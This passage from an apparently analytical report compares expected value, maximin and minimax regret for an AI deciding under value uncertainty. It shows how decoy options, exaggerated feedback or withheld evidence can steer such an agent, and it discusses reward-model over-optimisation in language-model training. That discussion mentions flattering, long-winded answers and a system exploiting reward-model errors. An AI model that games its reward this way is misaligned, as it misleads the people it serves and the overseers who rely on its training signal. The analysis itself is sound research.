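| Option | F | W | Regret under F | Regret under W | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drain fully | 10 | −6 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Drain partly | 6 | −1 | 4 | 13 | 13 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
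| Flood the farmland | −20 | 12 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

With the fourth proposal added, a minimax-regret agent that has to pick one option outright leaves the wetland alone instead of partly draining it. The opponent gets what she wants by making a proposal that had no chance of success. A developer could use the same trick to get the wetland drained. If the fourth proposal were instead to drain the whole valley, worth 15 under F and −20 under W, the agent would drain the wetland fully.

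Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is strictly better than all the others in at least one scenario, someone can make it the minimax-regret choice by adding a single suitably designed option.

Randomising makes things worse in the flooding example. The lottery that minimises the largest regret brings it down to 10, but the agent then drains partly with probability 10/13 and floods the farmland with probability 3/13, so it carries out the decoy nearly one time in four. Using a range of probabilities doesn't remove the problem either. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) describes a player who minimises regret over a set of probability distributions and is indifferent between three actions. If one becomes unavailable, she is no longer indifferent between the other two. The maximin counterpart of her rule never produces this kind of change.

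Adding the flooding proposal doesn't change the choice under maximin or expected value, as long as the designer's method for scaling the value functions doesn't depend on the list of options.

Minimax regret resists the kind of decoy that works best on people, an option that is worse than another in every respect. *Maximin Safety* (Gulko and Leung, 2018) recounts an experiment in which 36 per cent of participants chose a good pen over six dollars. In another group, which was also offered an ugly pen, 46 per cent chose the good one. Such a decoy is never the best option under any candidate value function, so adding it leaves the regrets of the other options unchanged. An added option can change the agent's choice only if it is better than every existing option under some candidate. That may be hard to fake if the agent estimates the values itself, but easy if it accepts the figures supplied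 with the proposal.

Anderson and Zachary suggest measuring each option against the median option in each scenario instead of the best one, since an extreme proposal hardly moves the median. This works for the wetland, where the agent chooses partial drainage with or without the flooding proposal. But useless proposals, which have no effect under ordinary minimax regret, can now change the agent's choice. Someone who adds two of them, each worth −20 under F and 0 under W, lowers the median under F from 6 to 0 and raises it under W from −1 to 0. The agent then leaves the wetland alone.

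### Misreporting values

So far the other party has taken the value functions as given. If the columns of the wetland table come from what farmers and birdwatchers tell the AI, each group can also gain by lying about its values. The figures below assume that the other group is honest and that the agent picks one option outright.

| Rule | Honest result | False report | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
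| Expected value | Drain fully | Birdwatchers multiply their values by 4 | Drain partly |
| Expected value | Drain fully | Birdwatchers multiply their values by 25 | Leave |
| Minimax regret | Drain partly | Birdwatchers multiply their values by 11 | Leave |
| Minimax regret | Drain partly | Farmers multiply their values by 1.6 | Drain fully |
| Maximin | Leave | Farmers subtract 2 from all their values | Drain partly |
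| Maximin | Leave | Farmers subtract 13 from all their values | Drain fully |

A party can gain by exaggerating under the first two rules, and under maximin by claiming to be badly off whatever happens. Fixing the status quo at 0 for everyone blocks that last lie, but a party can still gain by understating the value of a particular plan. For example, if one plan for a bird reserve is worth 1 to the farmers and 9 to the birdwatchers, and another is worth 2 to each, maximin selects the second. If the birdwatchers say that the second plan is worth only 0.5 to them, maximin selects the first, and they get 9 instead of 2.

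*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies the same incentives among the people whose comparisons developers use to train AI systems. It shows that neither maximising average value nor maximising the value of the worst-off person is *strategyproof*, so a person can sometimes get a better result by answering dishonestly.

In the paper's example of averaging, Ann (the name is added here) cares only about one feature of the outcome and Ben only about another. Policy A provides half a unit of each feature, and policy B provides three-quarters of a unit of Ann's and none of Ben's. If both are honest, A wins with a total of 1 to B's 0.75. If Ann claims to dislike Ben's feature as much as she likes her own, A's total falls to 0.5 and B wins, so she gets 0.75 instead of 0.5. The same lie also makes B win under minimax regret. Under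 maximin it only produces a tie, but a slightly stronger claim of dislike breaks the tie in B's favor.

Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which a single liar can make averaging produce a policy that is almost worthless to the group, even though a very good one was available. The liar disagrees with everyone else and exaggerates along a feature that nobody cares about.

However, any strategyproof method, meaning one that makes honesty the best policy for everyone, can end up with as little as $1/k$ of the best attainable average value when there are $k$ people. The proof relies on a classic theorem about voting, which implies that such a method must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options.

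Their compromise is to estimate each person's weight on every feature and take the median for each one. If three people give a feature weights of 1, 2 and 3, the third gains nothing by claiming 300. The method then picks the policy with the best worst case over the remaining statistical error. It is only approximately strategyproof, and the guarantee requires that a policy can adjust each feature independently of the others. The bound on its loss is of the order of

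$$\sqrt{d/k} + k\sqrt{d/n}$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ the number of comparisons each person makes. (This leaves out logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the possible policies.) Because of the $k$ in the second term, ten times as many people would each have to make a hundred times as many comparisons to keep that term the same. The proof also has the median approach the average as the group grows, which seems doubtful if a minority cares far more than everyone else. The median protects the group from a birdwatcher who exaggerates, but it also ignores one who really does care that much.

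Someone who can't change the reported values may still be able to add a candidate to the list. Under maximin or minimax regret, a resident who wants full drainage only has to get the flood-safety candidate added, however improbable it is. Under expected value, an improbable candidate would need extreme values, like those of the sacred-wetland candidate, to change the decision.

A minimax regret decision can depend on very few scenarios, as it did in British electricity planning. In 2015 National Grid, then the system operator, used the rule over 19 scenarios to recommend how much generating capacity to secure. Anderson and Zachary show that the two most extreme scenarios determined the answer, 47.8 gigawatts. The other 17 could have changed without affecting it, as long as they didn't become more extreme than those two. A government-appointed panel of experts later expressed concern about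 how extreme the two scenarios were, though nobody suggests that anyone rigged them.

### Choosing what the agent sees

Even someone who never lies can steer an agent by withholding evidence. In *Identification Design*, Rosenthal (2026) models a researcher who gives a policymaker accurate but incomplete data. The policymaker has no prior and applies maximin over every possibility that fits the data.

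In the paper's example, the policymaker must decide whether to treat everyone. Outcomes are either good (1) or bad (0), and people belong to one of two groups that differ in how often they were treated. In the full data, the average outcome is 0.25 without treatment and 0.125 with it. Rosenthal calculates the worst cases under two partial disclosures. The upper ends of the ranges and the last two columns are original to this report.

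| What the researcher discloses | Average if untreated | Average if treated | Maximin | Minimax regret, outright | Minimax regret, randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.25 | 0.125 | Don't treat | Don't treat | Never treats |
| Outcomes and treatments, but not groups | 0.05 to 0.55 | 0.10 to 0.60 | Treat | Treat | Treats with probability 0.55 |
| Everything except the outcomes of untreated people in one group | 0 to 0.50 | 0.125 | Treat | Don't treat | Treats with probability 0.25 |

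The last disclosure omits the outcomes of only a tenth of the people, yet it reverses the maximin choice. The agent still knows the exact result of treatment but cannot rule out that the alternative is worthless.

Rosenthal calls a decision problem *manipulable* if, whatever the truth and whichever action the researcher wants, some accurate disclosure makes that action optimal for a maximin policymaker. Rosenthal's main theorem is that a problem is manipulable exactly when every action has the same worst-case value before any disclosure. In that case the researcher never has to conceal more than one dimension of the data. All the treatment problems in the paper meet the condition, because under any treatment everybody might have the worst possible outcome.

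Knowing the researcher's motives doesn't necessarily help the policymaker. There is always a disclosure that the researcher would have chosen in every situation consistent with it, so the policymaker learns nothing from that choice beyond what the disclosure itself says.

Minimax regret protects the policymaker from exploitation only if he can randomise. If he must pick a single treatment, a researcher who discloses nothing makes every treatment's largest regret equal to the full gap between the best and worst outcomes, so all the treatments tie and any of them counts as optimal. If he randomises evenly among $n$ treatments, his largest regret is at most $(n-1)/n$ of that gap. If one treatment really gives everyone the worst outcome while the others give everyone the best, accurate data can't rule this out, so that treatment's largest regret is always the full gap. Randomising has a smaller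 largest regret, so no disclosure can make the policymaker choose that treatment.

This resistance is narrow. The researcher can't bring about every action in every case, but in the example above, hiding the groups still raises the probability of a harmful treatment from 0 to 0.55. Rosenthal also observes that real policymakers don't usually randomise.

With the status quo at 0, the wetland problem isn't manipulable in this sense, because the three options have different worst values. If W is right, no accurate evidence can get a maximin agent to drain, since leaving the wetland alone is worth 0 for certain. But if F is right, an opponent of drainage can prevent it just by keeping the evidence from the agent. In this problem, withholding evidence always favours the status quo.

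An expected-value agent is harder to influence, provided that it knows how the evidence was selected. Suppose a birdwatcher designs a survey whose result the AI will see, and the AI's prior on F is 0.8. A perfect survey would lead it to leave the wetland alone 20 per cent of the time. Her best design always reports W when W is right, and reports it slightly less than one time in 24 when F is right. A report of W then lowers the AI's probability for F to just below 1/7, so the AI leaves the wetland alone. This happens about 23 per cent of the time, and no other survey could raise that figure much further. An AI that mistook her survey for a neutral one could do much worse.

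### How realistic is each method?

Gustafsson considers it irrelevant how likely anyone is to meet a money pump, because whether preferences are rational shouldn't depend on luck, but a designer choosing a rule does have to consider that likelihood. Of the four methods, circular trading seems the least likely to succeed against a deployed system, because the other party has to know the candidate value functions quite precisely and the agent has to be free to make repeated trades. A record of past payments would expose the simplest version, though not the one that takes the money at the start. Such a trader has little opportunity to exploit an agent that computes one policy before it acts.

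Adding options is easier, because organisations often choose among proposals that outsiders submit. Anderson and Zachary describe three projects with additive costs. A planner who minimises maximum regret approves both X and Y when they are the only projects on the list, but only Y when project Z is added, even though Z itself is never approved. A competitor of X therefore has a reason to submit Z. National Grid has used minimax regret in its yearly decisions about which network projects to start. An AI that draws up its own list can have the same problem without an adversary, if its search finds a plan that is very good under one candidate and very bad under the rest.

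Misreporting needs even less skill. A person who rates an AI's answers doesn't have to know the decision rule to guess that strong opinions will count for more. The incentive mostly disappears when the candidates are hypotheses about one person's wishes and that person is the only one reporting. It is strongest when a system serves many people who disagree. (A system in training can also exploit errors in its reward model without any human dishonesty.)

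Selective evidence is already common in research that people do for other people. Rosenthal cites a study of observational papers in a leading political science journal. Over 30 per cent of the sampled papers reached statistical significance only through the choice of control variables, and they did not disclose or justify the effect of that choice. Journals and regulators respond by asking researchers to register their analysis before they see the results. A designer could ask the same of anyone who supplies an AI with data about what people want, and could have the AI request any missing breakdown before acting.

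## Which principles of rational choice support or count against regret?

A trader can lead a minimax-regret agent through a series of trades back to where it started, because adding a third option can change how the agent ranks two others. Expected value and maximin don't have this fault, but without a prior each has a different fault. John Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951, published in 1954) makes the comparison exact by listing simple conditions and checking which rules meet them.

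### Milnor's axioms

Milnor assumed that the agent has no idea which state of the world is the true one. For candidate value functions, his basic axioms say that the agent ranks all the options without cycles and prefers any option that is better under every candidate. They also include *symmetry*, which says that the labels on options and candidates make no difference. Three further demands look just as harmless:

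| Demand | Expected value, equal weights | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an option doesn't reorder the old ones | Met | Met | Broken |
| Adding a constant to one candidate's values changes nothing | Met | Broken | Met |
| Listing a candidate twice changes nothing | Broken | Met | Met |

The wetland example has shown all three failures, through the flooding proposal, the 7 points added to W, and the second copy of F. No rule can meet all three demands along with the basic axioms. Gustafsson (2022) gives a short proof of a closely related result in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, and one more step extends it to Milnor's demands.

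Suppose option A is worth 1 under the first candidate and 0 under the second, while option B is worth 0 under the first and 1 under the second. The two options tie by symmetry. Now split the second candidate into two versions that match on A and B but differ on a new option, C.

| Option | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2, version a | Candidate 2, version b |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
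| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A and B still tie, because neither the split nor the arrival of C may change their order. B and C tie by symmetry, since each is worth 1 under two candidates and 0 under one. So A ties with C, although C is better under one candidate and worse under none. For Gustafsson this is already a contradiction, because he assumes that an option like C must be better overall. Milnor assumed this only for an option that is better under every candidate, so his assumption requires another step. If C's extra point over A counts for nothing, then by symmetry and the demand about constants, a point under any single candidate counts for nothing. An option worth 0 under all three candidates would therefore tie with one worth 1 under all three, which no sensible agent accepts.

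Each rule departs from this argument at a different step. Expected value with equal weights ranks B above A once the second candidate is split. Maximin ranks A and C equally, but it still ranks an option that scores 1 everywhere above one that scores 0 everywhere, because constants affect its ranking. Minimax regret ranks all three options equally when all are available, but ranks C above A once B is removed.

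Critics of equal weights usually object that the result depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. Gustafsson replies that this objection "proves too much", since it applies to every rule that keeps the other principles. He considers counting two states as different only if some possible option has different outcomes in them, but expects this to increase the number of states enormously. Applied to values, this approach would count two value functions separately if they disagreed about any conceivable outcome, including ones the agent will never face.

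Another way out is to ban cycles of strict preference but allow cycles that include ties. Congar and Maniquet show in *A trichotomy of attitudes for decision-making under complete ignorance* that only three rules then satisfy a set of demands that includes duplication and strong dominance. One of them, the *protective criterion*, compares two options at the lowest value where they differ. It prefers the first option if the candidates under which it yields that value are a proper subset of those under which the second does. This rule ties A with B and B with C, but prefers C to A.

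A designer can also drop symmetry. An agent that gives F a considered probability of 0.8, and divides that 0.8 among any versions of F, meets all three demands. So does Jessica Taylor's low-impact agent, which applies maximin to values measured from a fixed status quo. A constant added to a candidate's values cancels out when they are measured this way, and new options don't move the baseline. The conflict therefore affects only an agent with no reason to single out any candidate or option, and few designers will be in exactly that position.

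### What maximin's axioms leave out

Letting constants matter has another drawback. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proved in 1951 that an agent must rank options by their best and worst values alone if it ignores labels and duplicates and its ranking of two options doesn't depend on which others are available. With ten candidates, for example, a plan worth 10 under nine of them and 0 under the tenth would have to tie with a plan worth 0 under nine and 10 under the tenth. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, a blog post that gives a simplified proof, calls the focus on extremes too restrictive. A commenter suggests that this focus arises because, without probabilities, there is no principled way to weight the cases in the middle.

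Milnor's axioms also support maximin less firmly than they seem to. Puppe and Schlag (2006) point out in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* that symmetry compares two states only if the same payoffs can occur in both. If every payoff in a recession is below every payoff in a boom, an agent could ignore the recession entirely and still satisfy Milnor's axioms. Similarly, a cautious agent could ignore the gloomy candidate, which rates every option near −100, and apply maximin to F and W without breaking any of these axioms, provided no possible option gets the same value from the gloomy candidate as from the others.

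With infinitely many states, maximin can even tie two options when one is better in every state. Mosquera, Borm and colleagues (2008), in *Characterizing cautious choice*, accept this because, they argue, the rule is for avoiding disasters, not for finding the best option. That seems a weak defence, since taking the worse option doesn't avoid any disaster. Deleting dominated options first, as Dominitz and Manski do, fixes the problem but makes maximin slightly dependent on the menu too. In the table above, A ties with B, but adding C to the menu eliminates A.

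### Independence and the sure-thing principle

The usual argument for expected value starts from the *independence axiom*. Under this axiom, an agent that prefers X to Y should also prefer a lottery between X and Z to a lottery between Y and Z with the same odds. The two lotteries give the same result if Z comes up, and otherwise the first gives the agent the option it prefers. Savage's *sure-thing principle* applies the same reasoning to events without known odds. If two options have the same consequences unless some event happens, the choice between them should depend only on their consequences if it does happen.

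Maximin violates independence. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a bird reserve, worth 0 under F and 4 under W, goes ahead. If the reserve doesn't go ahead, the AI chooses between a farm scheme worth 4 under F and 0 under W, and a shared scheme worth 1 under both.

| Plan | F, before the toss | W, before the toss | Worst before | Worst once the reserve is ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm scheme | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
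| Shared scheme | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Before the toss, a maximin agent plans the farm scheme, because the possible reserve balances it. After the toss, it prefers the shared scheme, a reversal like the one in Taylor's signal example. Minimax regret selects the farm scheme both before and after the toss. The reserve adds as much to the benchmark as to the agent's own result, so the toss only halves every regret. Stoye (2011), in *Theory and Decision*, finds that independence is the axiom that selects minimax regret over maximin.

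Independence leads to expected value only if the agent also ranks options the same way whatever else is available. For example, suppose full drainage is worth (10, −6) under F and W, and partial drainage is worth (6, −1). Subtracting 6 from both F values and adding 6 to both W values gives (4, 0) for full drainage and (0, 5) for partial. If the agent values a point under W as much as a point under F, then (0, 5) is as good as (5, 0), which beats (4, 0), so it chooses partial drainage. If it takes four points under W to match one under F, then (0, 5) is only as good as (1.25, 0), so the agent chooses full drainage. An expected-value agent would make the same choices with priors of 0.5 and 0.8 on F, so the exchange rate acts as a prior even if the agent never states one.

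Savage proved a much more general result from seven postulates about choices between acts. Anderson and Zachary conclude from this and later theorems that a rule that doesn't imply probabilities will sometimes break an axiom that one might think rational. They add that each theorem needs its own assumptions. Savage's requires infinitely many states, and many later ones require the agent to rank lotteries over actions.

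*On rereading Savage* (2021) recounts that the statistician Dennis Lindley thought it was up to non-Bayesians to say which axiom they reject. Defenders of maximin reject independence because it leaves no room for hedging between candidates, while defenders of minimax regret reject the requirement that one ranking hold across all menus.

Savage required outcomes to keep the same ranking in every state, so that an agent's bet on an event reveals how probable it thinks the event is, and not how much it would enjoy the prize if the event happened. This requirement can fail when the uncertainty is about values, and it fails here because F and W rank outcomes in opposite ways by definition. An exchange rate of four to one could therefore mean that F is four times as probable as W, or that they are equally probable and F's scale is four times as large. The axioms may push an agent towards a weighted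 sum, but they don't supply the probabilities or the scales.

### Sets of priors

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler found a weaker form of independence that maximin does satisfy. It applies only when the common alternative Z has the same value in every state. If the reserve in the coin example were replaced with something worth 2 under both candidates, the plans would be worth (3, 1) and (1.5, 1.5) before the toss, and a maximin agent would pick the shared scheme both times. Gilboa and Schmeidler also assumed that a mixture of two equally good options is never worse than either. They proved that an agent who meets both conditions and some standard axioms acts as if it had a set of priors and ranked options by their lowest expected value over the set.

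This gives an axiomatic basis for using a set of priors, the middle course between one prior and none. But the set comes from the agent's choices, so a wide set may reflect caution as much as ignorance. The axiom also presupposes outcomes with the same value under every candidate, so someone must already have fixed a common zero point and scale.

The economists Takashi Hayashi and Jörg Stoye did the same for regret over a set of priors, as Halpern and Leung note. They couldn't start from a single ranking of options, because there isn't one. *Choice Structures in Games* explains that regret requires a *choice function*, which records what the agent picks from each menu. Puppe and Schlag make the difference between the two rules very clear. Both satisfy the same six basic axioms, and two further conditions separate them:

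| Condition | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| When a new option may reorder the old ones | Never | Only if it is strictly best under some candidate |
| Which common alternatives leave a preference unchanged | Those with one value under every candidate | All of them |

Neither column is obviously more rational. A designer has to decide whether it is worse for a choice to depend on options the agent turns down or on events it can't affect.

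Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats menu dependence as a sign of ambiguity. Under a single prior, minimizing regret leads to the same choices as maximizing expected value, so adding options never reorders the others. If adding options does reorder them, the agent must be using more than one prior. To stop a regret-minimizing agent from abandoning its plans when data arrive, Lim and Park require its choices to obey the sure-thing principle across possible data. They prove that the resulting rule contains one unique probability distribution and a set of priors for each possible observation. Consistency over time therefore requires part of the prior that minimax regret was meant to avoid.

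### The case for regret

Minimax regret is easy to defend as an alternative to maximin. In an example from the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, minimax regret accepts a bet that would almost certainly win a million pounds but might lose a penny, while maximin rejects it because of the possible loss.

The main attraction of minimax regret over expected value is that it needs no prior. Dominitz and Manski question the prior in AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's well-known definition of intelligence, which averages an agent's performance over all possible environments and gives simple ones more weight. They know of no serious reason to think that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. This doubt seems even stronger for human values, because "people want as much farmland as possible" is simpler than almost anything real people want.

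However, leaving out probabilities can make the choice depend on very few scenarios, as happened in National Grid's decision on generating capacity. Anderson and Zachary show that when a planner sets $n$ continuous quantities, at most $n+1$ scenarios determine the minimax choice. Public bodies like regret because a fixed procedure protects them from suspicions of favouritism, but a firm can still influence the result if it can add a project to the list.

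Manski defends minimax regret on the grounds that maximum regret measures how far an action can fall short of the best one. In prediction problems with squared-error loss, maximum regret equals the maximum mean squared error, a measure statisticians already use. Bounding this shortfall is valuable when nobody can say which state is likely. It doesn't limit how bad the outcome can be, though, because an agent can end up in a ruined valley with zero regret if no other action would have done better.

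Regret also excludes costs that no decision can change. In Anderson and Zachary's example of British electricity planning, if homes switch to hydrogen heating, the country will pay for hydrogen infrastructure however much generating capacity the planner buys. A planner who minimises the largest total cost would let that bill influence the choice of capacity, but calculating regret subtracts it.

They test the idea with random costs between 0 and 1 for three options in two equally likely scenarios. Minimising the largest cost gives an average cost of 0.3429, and minimising the largest regret gives 0.3286. The lowest possible average, from minimising expected cost, is 0.325 (calculated for this report), so minimax regret comes very close to it. But the test favours minimax regret, because the rule treats the two scenarios alike and the test makes them equally likely. The hydrogen example also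 supports any rule that ignores constants, including maximin measured from a status quo.

Dominitz and Manski say that decision theory doesn't rank expected value, maximin or minimax regret as more intelligent than the others. In their view, an agent shows intelligence in which states it considers. An agent that considers too few shows "incredible certitude", and some good options will look dominated. If the wetland AI dropped W, for instance, full drainage would dominate every other option. Considering too many states means throwing away credible information, which they call nihilism. So a superintelligent AI might use any of the three rules, and its designers could not count on greater intelligence to settle the choice.

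### The case against regret

The statistician Herman Chernoff set out the main objections in 1954. One is that a small advantage under one candidate can outweigh large advantages under many. Suppose plan X falls 10 points short under one candidate and is best under nineteen others, while plan Y is best under the one and falls 9 points short under the nineteen. Minimax regret selects Y, even though Y's average shortfall with equal weights is 8.55 points and X's is 0.5.

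Chernoff also doubted that differences in utility measure regret, since a fall from 5 to 3 may not be as bad as a fall from 11 to 9. For an AI, this is the problem of comparing points under F with points under W. Expected value has the same problem, but under that rule a low probability can offset high stakes.

A deeper worry is that regret measures each option against the best one under each candidate. An agent that doesn't know which candidate is right can't reliably choose the best option, so it is unclear why it should care about falling short of that benchmark. The benchmark cancels out under expected value, but it can decide the result under minimax regret.

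Gulko and Leung show that the axioms don't single out this benchmark. Their rule, *maximin safety*, measures how far each option is above the worst available one under each candidate, and chooses the option whose smallest margin is largest. For the wetland, the smallest margins are 0 for full drainage, 5 for partial drainage and 0 for leaving, so it chooses partial drainage, as minimax regret does. They consider its axioms about as reasonable as those of regret. Regret has one practical advantage, because options that nobody would want can change the choice under maximin safety.

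The strongest reason to use the best option as the benchmark is probably accountability. People may learn later whether F or W was right, and will then compare what the AI did with what it could have done. But a fair judge would also consider what the AI could have known. They wouldn't blame it for missing the best option under a very improbable candidate, just as they wouldn't blame a doctor for not treating a disease that the patient almost certainly didn't have.

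Menu dependence remains the most common objection to minimax regret. In a standard example, a doctor who must classify a patient as tubercular or not chooses "tubercular". When a nurse points out that "undecided" is also allowed, the doctor switches to "not tubercular".

Such a switch sometimes makes sense. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant orders salmon instead of steak, then changes to steak when he learns that the kitchen also serves snails and frogs' legs. He dislikes both, but their presence suggests a good kitchen. The wetland AI could reason similarly if someone proposed flooding the farmland, since the proposal is some evidence that people care a lot about herons. But in both cases the information from the new option justifies the switch, and an expected-value agent can use that information by changing its prior. Minimax regret can change the choice even when the new option carries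 no information.

A better defence is that new options change what is at stake. When a hospital acquires a drug that cures one possible disease, overlooking that disease becomes a more serious failure, even if the doctor decides not to prescribe the drug. On this view, the doctor can reasonably move towards a treatment that partly protects against the disease. The argument is strongest for options that someone could realistically have taken, and it gives little reason to count a proposal that an opponent of drainage submits just to change the benchmark.

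### What philosophers say about moral uncertainty

Philosophers have debated the same choice of decision rule for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend *maximising expected choiceworthiness*, a form of expected value. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons a theory gives for it, and the rule picks the option with the highest average across theories, weighted by the person's confidence in each. They argue mainly by analogy that if people should weigh probabilities and stakes when unsure of the facts, it would be odd to do something quite different when unsure about morality.

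They limit the rule to theories that share a common scale. They recommend equalising the variances first when theories measure how much better one option is than another but have no common unit. For a theory that only ranks options, they use a *Borda score*, which is the number of other options that an option beats. With a prior of 0.8 on F, the weighted scores are 1.6 for full drainage, 1 for partial drainage and 0.4 for leaving.

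Under a rival view, *my favourite theory*, people should follow the theory they find most probable. Under *my favourite option*, they should pick whichever option is most likely to be right. Neither needs a common scale or gives influence to improbable theories with huge stakes. But neither can select partial drainage, because it isn't best under F or under W. That seems a serious objection to both, since uncertain people often want compromises. My favourite theory is also sensitive to how finely someone divides the theories. If F were split into five slightly different versions, each with probability 0.16, W would become the favourite at 0.2.

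Minimax regret plays a much smaller part in this debate, largely because most participants assume that people have degrees of belief in moral theories. Someone who accepts that assumption has little reason to ignore those beliefs when choosing. An AI whose training data can't separate F from W is in a different position, so the analogy with a thoughtful person who is 80 per cent sure of something may not apply to it.

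### Regret as a feeling

*Regret theory*, which the decision theorist David Bell and the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed separately in 1982, is a different idea with a confusingly similar name. It describes how people choose when they expect to feel bad about having missed something better. Unlike minimax regret, it uses probabilities. In a simple version, a person prefers option $a$ to option $b$ if

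$$\sum_i p_i\, Q\big(V_i(a) - V_i(b)\big) > 0$$

where $Q$ exaggerates large differences. If $Q$ left every difference as it was, this would just be expected value.

Suppose $Q$ cubes each difference, and the choice is between draining the wetland fully and leaving it alone. The gain of 10 under F counts as 1,000, and the loss of 6 under W counts as 216. A person with this $Q$ drains the wetland if the probability of F is above 0.18, compared with 0.375 for expected value. A person who uses minimax regret to choose outright between the two options drains it whatever the probability.

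Regret theory aims to explain choices that expected utility can't, such as giving up some expected money to avoid regret. Anderson and Zachary note that researchers still dispute the evidence, and that many prefer *prospect theory*, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses. Even if regret theory describes people accurately, it wouldn't follow that an AI should minimise its largest regret on their behalf. But it would make it harder to learn from their choices. A rater who dreads missing something good may not choose what she would on reflection, and a system that treats her comparisons as her considered preferences would overstate how much she cares about the largest differences.

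## What happens when language models are trained by each rule?

When developers fit a reward model to people's choices between a language model's answers, they usually assume that the probability of a person preferring answer $a$ to answer $b$ depends on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

The language model is then trained to produce answers that score highly. The model is the policy, and it gives each possible answer to a prompt some probability. Each plausible reward model is a candidate value function.

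*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) describes the standard demonstration of how this training can fail. In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained a language model against one reward model and graded it with a stronger "gold" reward model, which stood in for people's real preferences. The training score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell. This is called *over-optimisation*, and it happens because a reward model learns from a limited sample of answers, while training pushes the language model towards answers unlike those in the sample, including some that the reward model overrates. Long-winded and flattering answers are common results.

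The usual remedy is a penalty on *KL divergence*, which measures how far the language model's answer probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, normally the same model before this stage of training. The penalty limits the damage, but it doesn't correct the errors in the score, and it discourages good answers that the reference model would rarely give. The three decision rules could be used to change the score instead.

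### Averages and minimums

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) replaces the single reward model with an ensemble of several, and compares three ways to combine their scores:

- **The mean.** This is expected value with equal probabilities on the reward models.
- **The lowest score.** This is a form of maximin.
- **The mean minus a multiple of the variance.** This lowers the score of an answer when the models disagree about it.

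Suppose four of five reward models correctly score a flattering answer at 0, the fifth scores it at 10, and all five score an honest answer at 1. The flattering answer has a mean of 2, so training on the mean favours it. Its lowest score is 0, so training on the minimum favours the honest answer. The minimum protects against a bad answer as long as at least one reward model doesn't overrate it.

Taking the minimum separately for every answer is more pessimistic than maximin over whole policies. In the earlier example with two doors, a coin toss guaranteed 1/2. With a separate minimum for each door, the coin toss scores 0, the same as choosing either door, so the agent has no reason to hedge.

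The minimum, like other forms of maximin, depends on each model's zero point, which human comparisons don't determine. When Wang and colleagues compared ensembles with their own method, they first subtracted each model's running average and divided by its standard deviation. This is variance normalisation, with the answers seen in training as the list of options.

### One formula for all three

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one expression. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of training described above.) They give each answer a probability distribution $p$ over scores, which an ensemble can approximate, and train on

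$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

This number is the solution to a game. An adversary may replace $p$ with any other distribution $Q$ to lower the average score, but pays $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two:

$$\tilde r = \min_Q \Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, p)\Big\}$$

If $\beta$ is very large, the adversary leaves the weights almost unchanged and the result is close to the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the adversary moves all the weight to the lowest score and the result approaches the minimum. Intermediate values of $\beta$ give results between the two, roughly as the width of the set of priors did in the wetland example.

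Suppose eight of ten reward models score a suspicious answer at 1 and the other two score it at −1. The mean is 0.6. At $\beta = 1$ the formula gives

$$-\log\big(0.8\,e^{-1} + 0.2\,e^{1}\big) = -\log 0.838 \approx 0.18$$

The adversary raises the combined weight of the two sceptical models from 0.2 to about 0.65. If a safe answer scores 0.4 from every model, training on the mean favours the suspicious answer, while training at $\beta = 1$ favours the safe one.

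| $\beta$ | Formula | Mean minus variance$/2\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.60 |
| Approaching 0 | −1 | No lower limit |

The last column is the variance rule, which matches the exact formula when the scores follow a bell curve. These scores don't, and once $\beta$ falls below 0.2 the variance rule gives the answer a score below −1, lower than any of the ten models gave it. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the rule as the default for small ensembles, because a single low score can dominate the exact formula. But they calculate that a variance estimated from five models has a relative error of about 71 per cent, so the size of the penalty depends a good deal on chance.

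They set $\beta$ equal to the weight on the ordinary KL penalty, which saves a tuning step. They concede that the two weights serve different purposes, since the KL weight limits how far the language model may move and $\beta$ limits how wrong the reward models may be.

The formula is pessimistic because its derivation assumes an adversary. Hahami and colleagues also give a derivation without an adversary, which treats training as Bayesian inference and gives the same formula with both minus signs removed. The suspicious answer then scores 0.81, above its mean, because disagreement raises the score instead of lowering it.

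### When the minimum does worse than the mean

If answers are ranked by their minimum score across several reward models, one low score is enough to rule out an answer. Suppose nine of ten models score a good answer at 1, the tenth mistakenly scores it at −1, and all ten score a dull answer at 0. The good answer has the higher mean, 0.8 to 0, but the dull one has the higher minimum, 0 to −1. If each model has an independent 5 per cent chance of badly underrating a good answer, an ensemble of ten will rule out about 40 per cent of good answers, and a larger ensemble will rule out more.

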